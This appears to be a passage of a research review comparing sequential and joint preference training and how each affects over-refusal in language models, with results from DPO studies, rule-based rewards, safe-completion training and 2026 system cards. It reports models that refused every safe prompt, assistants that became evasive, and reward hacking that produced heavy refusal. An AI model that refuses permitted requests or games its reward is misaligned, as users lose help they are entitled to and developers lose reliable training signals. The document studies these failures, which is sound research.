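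Using the reversed models improved the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the helpfulness score rose from 1.45 with the helpful and harmless changes alone to 2.00 with the full vectors, and the harmlessness score rose from 1.27 to 3.25. Part of this improvement may come from the full vectors being longer. The helpful and unhelpful changes point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.71, so if they are equally long, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either. Scaling up the helpful and harmless changes by that factor would make the comparison fairer.

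The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The refusal rate is measured on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions, and GPT-4o gave the other scores. Reward Soup trains separate models by reinforcement learning and averages their weights.

| Method | Questions refused | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 5.81 | 8.60 | 31 hours |
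| Safe RLHF | 21.2% | 5.94 | 8.44 | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 6.5% | 5.42 | 5.94 | 1 hour |
| DPO, safety-first labels | 6.7% | 5.60 | 6.53 | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 10.1% | 6.09 | 8.04 | 4 hours |

All of these models refused some ordinary questions, even though none was trained first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Models trained with BFPO or the safety-first labels refused least but were also much less safe, so their low refusal rates are not clear evidence of a better trade-off. The evidence is stronger for preference vectors, which led to half as many refusals as the reinforcement learning methods and only slightly lower harmlessness. On the other two models, the vectors led to more refusals, 16.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 26.3% for Mistral-7B.

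When Liang and colleagues built the vectors from reinforcement learning models instead of DPO models, the merged models refused between 69.8% and 82.5% of the questions. Lou and colleagues' sequential run had a lower refusal rate, 46%, but on different questions. Liang and colleagues attribute heavy refusal under reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a model exploits rewards that are too high for cautious answers. The strength of the merger may also contribute, because Reward Soup halves each change, while a preference vector at η = 1 can up to double it. Lowering η_S might therefore remove many of these refusals, but the published refusal rates are for a single setting.

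### Staged and joint training on the same data

Most of these comparisons change the loss or the labels as well as the number of stages. The MORA experiments come closest to isolating the effect of stages, since they used the same kinds of prompts and the same DPO loss for both methods. Joint training scored 8 to 19 points higher in helpfulness than training in stages, with about equal harmlessness. This is probably because joint training, like replay, continues to train the model on helpfulness pairs while it learns harmlessness.

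Lou and colleagues also used the same base models, responses and β for both approaches. The table gives SPO's win rates, so a lower figure means a stronger competing method.

| SPO's opponent | HH-RLHF helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-data DPO, 7B | 87.3% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 55.4% |
| Plain sequential DPO, 7B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-data DPO, 13B | 59.9% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 60.0% |
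| Plain sequential DPO, 13B | 81.5% | 81.5% | 57.5% | 54.3% |

Mixing the data made the 7B model less harmless and no more helpful. It made the 13B model much more helpful and only slightly less harmless. Ranking the harmless pairs at random hurt the mixed models at both sizes, so these results probably understate what joint training can do. They still show that removing the stages is not enough by itself.

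Two other comparisons keep the data and base models fixed but vary the loss. Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models with SACPO in stages and with SafeDPO in a single stage, and describe both methods as having much the same trade-off curve between helpfulness and safety. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared SPO with joint methods on HelpSteer2, using helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following. With a 7B Qwen model, SPO won 41.2% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, MODPO won 52.8%, and the paper's own joint method won 58.5%.

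This is weaker evidence for joint training than it appears, because SimPO won 56.1% while training on a single overall preference. SimPO is a relative of DPO that uses the average log probability per token and needs no reference model. Its result suggests that the choice of loss can matter more than whether a method handles several preferences together. With a 14B model, SPO and MODPO were about level on AlpacaEval 2, at 55.9% and 55.7%, and SPO led on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, by 71.2% to 68.8%. The comparison provides little evidence about refusals because none of the preferences was harmlessness.

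### The order of the stages

The order of the stages makes no difference in theory and usually little in practice. Wachi and colleagues mostly got comparable models whichever stage came first, and Bhandari and colleagues' final HH-RLHF models had similar margins in both orders. The exceptions suggest that an earlier preference is at risk when the next stage can change the model a lot. Wachi and colleagues' model trained on safety first did badly when both stages used a very small β, but its weakness was in helpfulness, the preference trained last, which simple forgetting can't explain. Lou and colleagues used a different order for each version of their data, so they did not isolate the effect of order. In both cases, though, plain sequential DPO was weak on the earlier preference, which was helpfulness with the altered data and harmlessness with the original. Training on helpfulness last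 may therefore reduce refusals but make the model less safe.

### When a separate stage is still needed

Joint training requires all the preferences and data at the start. A developer who discovers a new kind of harmful request after releasing a model, or who downloads an open model without its training data, has to update the existing model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this case with Zephyr, a model already trained for helpfulness with DPO. Zephyr wrote two responses to each of 9,000 harmful prompts. A classifier identified about 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful responses, and a ranking model judged which of the two responses to each was more helpful. Further training on this set with BFPO raised the share of harmless replies from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO raised it to 74.4%. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 11.0 to 14.4 with BFPO and to 13.1 with DPO. A later safety stage therefore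 need not reduce helpfulness on ordinary requests, at least when it is short and uses the model's own responses. It is unknown whether the updated models refused more borderline prompts.

Another way to update a model is to add preference vectors. Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and for emotionally supportive counselling to a 3B model that already had the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. They did not retrain the existing vectors, and each new preference needed only its own pair of models. Scores for both new qualities improved, but the helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. Both remained well above the base model's scores of 0.25 and −2.27.

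## Over-refusal in deployed models

Most experiments so far have used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and public datasets consisting mostly of dangerous requests. Commercial developers have seen the same failure in much larger models. Anthropic trained assistants that evaded controversial questions, and OpenAI once trained a model that refused every safe prompt in its test set. But the developers who have described their methods in detail kept rewarding helpfulness while they taught safety, so their pipelines differ from plain sequential DPO. Deployed models also seem to learn to refuse easily, but they probably don't reach the extreme refusal rate in Lou and colleagues' experiment.

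### Anthropic's evasive assistants

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 52 billion parameters, with one preference model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained model's scores on dangerous prompts rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data, but its scores on ordinary prompts stayed in the middle, which suggested that it could still have become much more helpful. The researchers expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very useful. They reasoned that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on a harmful prompt, and that a model only has to recognize harmful requests to respond this way.

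A refusal already scored about as well as any reply could, so more data of the same kind would not have fixed over-refusal. The model could learn from the comparisons which replies to avoid, but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator" that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. In the meantime, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which partly fixed the problem.

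Anthropic's researchers described the same assistant more bluntly in *Constitutional AI*. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies. In their new method, a helpful model answers a harmful prompt, critiques its answer using a written principle and then rewrites it. For example, when a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommends an app, then rewrites its answer to warn that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers train a pretrained model on these revisions and then apply reinforcement learning.

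Like sequential alignment, this process starts from a helpful model and adds harmlessness later, but the preference model in its final step combines human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. A needless refusal can therefore still lose reward at the end of training, unlike in plain sequential DPO.

Bai and colleagues also found some evidence that size helps. They trained preference models of different sizes with the loss

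L = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models were probably better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. The researchers warned that studying only small models could be misleading, because the training they used reduced small models' general abilities but improved those of the 13B and 52B models. Results from 7B models may therefore overstate how much safety training reduces helpfulness. But the 13-million-parameter model is far smaller than any model in the DPO experiments, and preference models only score replies, so these results are weak evidence about how often a large assistant refuses.

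### How Meta's models responded to more safety data

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Judged by average scores alone, more safety data greatly improved safety and left helpfulness unchanged.

When the researchers talked to the models, they noticed that versions with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously. They used a classifier to count refusals on ordinary prompts and on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. On both sets, false refusals increased with the amount of safety data. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but a much larger share of the borderline ones, where words such as "bomb" could mislead it.

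Lou and colleagues' collapsed model came from the same Llama 2 family. Meta mixed about nine helpfulness examples with each safety example, while Lou and colleagues used only harmlessness preferences in their harmlessness stage. The two projects differ in too many other ways to attribute the different outcomes to the mixture alone, but Llama 2 models can evidently learn a lot about safety without refusing everyday requests.

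Meta's researchers also generated safe answers by putting an instruction to be responsible or respectful in front of a prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. Doing this on ordinary prompts made answers worse and led to more false refusals, so they used the method only on adversarial prompts where a safety reward model preferred the new answer to the old one.

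More safety data does not always increase refusals, though. *Refuse without Refusal* varied the number of safety examples for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts the model answered in each case.

| Reply to harmful prompts in training | 256 examples | 512 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| Refusal and reasons | 39% | 37% | 36% |
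| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 71% |

Quadrupling the data halved the share of safe prompts that the model answered when the data used bare refusals, but made no clear difference when it used reasons alone. The pattern was the same on OKTest, a second set of safe prompts, where the share fell from 44% to 26% with bare refusals and rose from 60% to 64% with reasons alone. Meta's finding may therefore depend partly on the wording of the refusals in its safety examples. Its researchers seem to have considered this later, since they wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals for Llama 3 and checked all new safety data against it.

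*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used DPO to train models of up to 405 billion parameters. Meta combined all the helpfulness and safety data in supervised fine-tuning and added a set of borderline prompts. It then included adversarial and borderline examples in the preference data for DPO. Throughout, it tracked the rates of false refusals and unsafe replies, and compared different data mixtures at different model sizes. These precautions follow from the data view, but Meta used several of them together, so we can't tell from the finished models which one mattered most.

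### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's worst case of over-refusal came from human rankings. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had experienced annotators rate four replies to each of several thousand safety-related prompts, many of which the model was supposed to answer. They trained a reward model on these ratings and a much larger set of helpfulness rankings. After reinforcement learning, the language model had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the test set.

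A gap in the reward model's safety data caused the over-refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their poorly rated replies, so the data contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety data made up only about 1% of its training data. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker replies to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the retrained model no longer refused everything.

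This is some of the best evidence for the data view from any commercial developer, because the researchers fixed the collapse by changing the examples. They used a reward model and reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how the same correction would affect DPO. But it suggests that developers cannot rely on a large helpfulness dataset to prevent over-refusal if refusals are never marked as bad in it.

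Mu and colleagues' alternative was to write down which kind of reply each prompt should get. Under their policy, a request for criminal advice gets a short refusal without a lecture, a user who talks about self-harm gets a sympathetic one, and a safe request gets a full answer. A language model acting as a grader then checks simple statements about each reply, such as whether it apologizes, judges the user or complies. The total reward is

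R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that a statement is true, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic replies with a known ranking, using the loss

max( 0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply) ).

This loss falls to zero once the better reply leads by at least 1, so training then stops widening the gap.

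A simpler version with hand-set weights shows how the reward works. It adds 1 for an ideal reply and ⅓ for an acceptable reply with flaws in style. It subtracts ⅓ for an unacceptable but harmless reply and 1 for forbidden content. The example below uses invented helpfulness rewards and assumes the grader is certain.

| Request | Reply | Helpfulness reward | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
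| Write malware in C++ | Working program | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Write malware in C++ | Refusal that scolds the user | 0.3 | +0.33 | 0.63 |
| Write malware in C++ | Short, polite refusal | 0 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Kill a Python process | Full answer | 1.5 | +1 | 2.5 |
| Kill a Python process | Short, polite refusal | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The same polite refusal gains a point on the first request but loses a third of a point on the second. If the model refuses needlessly during training, it loses reward immediately, even if no one collected an example of that mistake. On the malware request, the polite refusal scores only 0.5 higher than the program, so the fitting loss would still be 0.5 and would increase the weights.

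The main experiment compared three models about the size of GPT-4. The first two result columns come from the researchers' own blind review of replies. The other columns come from automated grading on 198 safe XSTest prompts and on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered | Safe replies on WildChat |
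|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 100% | 69.3% |
| Corrected human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Even after the correction, the model trained on human ratings refused 15.3% of the safe prompts in the blind review. Rule-based rewards reduced this to 3.0%, but unsafe replies on WildChat rose from 0.2% to 4.0%. In a test on smaller models, adding the rules to the reward model built from human ratings reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points, so the method is useful even when a developer already has a reward model that favours refusals.

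XSTest alone would have missed most of the refusals of safe prompts. The reviewers had 283 safe prompts, about 198 from XSTest and the rest from real conversations that a moderation filter had flagged. If the model trained on human ratings refused only about nine of the XSTest prompts, as the automated result suggests, it must have refused roughly 40% of the others. The prompts from real conversations may also be closer to what users ask than XSTest's short trick questions are.

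Over-refusal also fell as the grader grew. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. With a weak grader, the reward mostly encouraged refusing. The researchers found a clear trade-off when they changed the ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, so a developer still has to choose that ratio well.

### Safe-completion training

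Rule-based rewards depend on first deciding whether a prompt deserves an answer. That decision is hard for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Pyrotechnic material is common in fireworks, so the request may be innocent. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned when to refuse, gave full specifications. When the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused outright.

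Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply rather than the user's apparent intent. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt then earns

r = h · s.

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that seriously violates the safety policy has s = 0, one that follows the policy has s = 1, and a minor violation falls in between. A reply can have a high h if it does what the user asked, or if it refuses with good reasons and offers useful alternatives. The following scores for the pyrotechnics request are invented to illustrate this.

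| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| No figures, but points to safety standards and manufacturers' data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same, with a few borderline details | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

GPT-5's actual reply resembled the third row. It declined to give figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

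A bare refusal gets a low reward on any prompt, even a dangerous one, which removes much of the incentive to refuse everything. In the weighted sum used in Safe RLHF, enough helpfulness can outweigh harm if λ is low. Multiplying the scores prevents this when s is zero, because the reward is then zero however helpful the reply is. Helpfulness can still make up for a minor violation, though. If the borderline details in the last row had raised h to 1.0 at the same s, that reply would have tied with the fully safe one.

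To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones.

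Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy then compared replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies as safe, compared with 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%. Those two models differ in many respects besides safety training, so the first pair is better evidence of that training's effect.

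The safe-completion models' unsafe replies tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results strongly support the new reward but are less direct evidence about over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues report how helpful the safe replies were, on a scale that gives a bare refusal the lowest score. A model can therefore gain a lot by refusing malicious requests more constructively, and the largest gain in the controlled experiment was on those requests. Only the small improvement on benign prompts bears on over-refusal, and it could come from fewer refusals or from better answers.

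A test that counts only outright refusals will also miss cases where a model gives a borderline answer but withholds harmless details. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their *FalseReject* benchmark, which separates direct refusals, safe partial answers and full compliance. Safe-completion training is designed to produce more of these partial answers.

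### Over-refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports detailed results for requests about sensitive subjects that a model should answer and for clearly harmful requests. Both sets covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran each test through its developer interface (API), first with no system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and then with the system prompt from its Claude.ai website.

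| Model | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | Harmless replies to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
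| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – | 97.09% | – |

On the API, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest benign requests but also gave the largest number of harmful replies. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it would not name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of these replies discouraged drug use, but they also show that a refusal at the start of a reply does not reliably indicate what the rest contains.

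The system prompt made all four models that were tested with and without it safer, but it also made them refuse more benign requests. The weights were the same in both tests, so a few instructions can move a finished model along the trade-off between refusing too much and too little without further training. The over-refusal rates remained low, but the proportional increases were large. Sonnet 5's rate, for example, rose from 0.59% to 1.54%.

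Rates this close to zero also suggest that the test has become too easy to separate the best models. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, since it had already included harder, experimental tests in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. The September figures also predate the company's newest model, Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

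OpenAI has made a similar claim but gives no comparable rate. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The prompts included difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke the model. Improvement on both measures would mean a better trade-off, not just a more permissive model, but the size of the improvement matters as much as its direction.

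Users can meet many more refusals than these tests suggest, because a deployed product can include systems besides the model that block requests. Fable has separate classifiers that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic ran its over-refusal test without them. The company acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some benign uses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports on tests of the earlier Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of tasks in its general index went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Most were science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

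Those results do not contradict Anthropic's rate of 0.01% for Fable 5, because the firms tested the whole product on different and often technical questions, while Anthropic tested the model without its classifiers. A biologist gets no answer whether the classifier or the model blocks the question, but the difference matters for research on preference training, because a classifier's mistakes are not evidence of what DPO or reinforcement learning did to the model's weights.

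Independent tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid this problem if researchers run the model alone. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests for GOAL, the released Llama 2 13B answered no more of the hard OR-Bench prompts than the 7B version, so more parameters do not reliably reduce over-refusal. But the models are old and the prompts are unusually hard, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer open models refuse ordinary users.

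### What the rates reveal about training

The developers' papers from 2022 to 2025 explain much about data and rewards, whereas the 2026 safety reports mainly give outcomes. Anthropic's September card states that Fable 5.1 was post-trained to align its behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, but does not give the order of the stages or the loss. A low over-refusal rate might come from joint training, better borderline examples, a different reward or some combination of these, and a high rate would be just as hard to attribute to sequential training.

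According to the card, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, and outside evaluators may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic can therefore separate harmlessness training from the rest, at least for testing. This is one clue about how the company organizes its training, but it is consistent with both a harmlessness stage after a helpfulness stage and two separate runs from a common starting point.

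Bilibili's *Index SLM Technical Report* discloses more about its DPO data, but the model is too small to provide much evidence about scale.

Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests on the API, so whatever training order and loss Anthropic used did not leave the model with a general habit of refusing sensitive questions. A modern assistant can evidently learn to decline most harmful requests without that habit. To find out whether the order of training contributes to over-refusal, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in when they learn harmlessness. Yuan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the reward.
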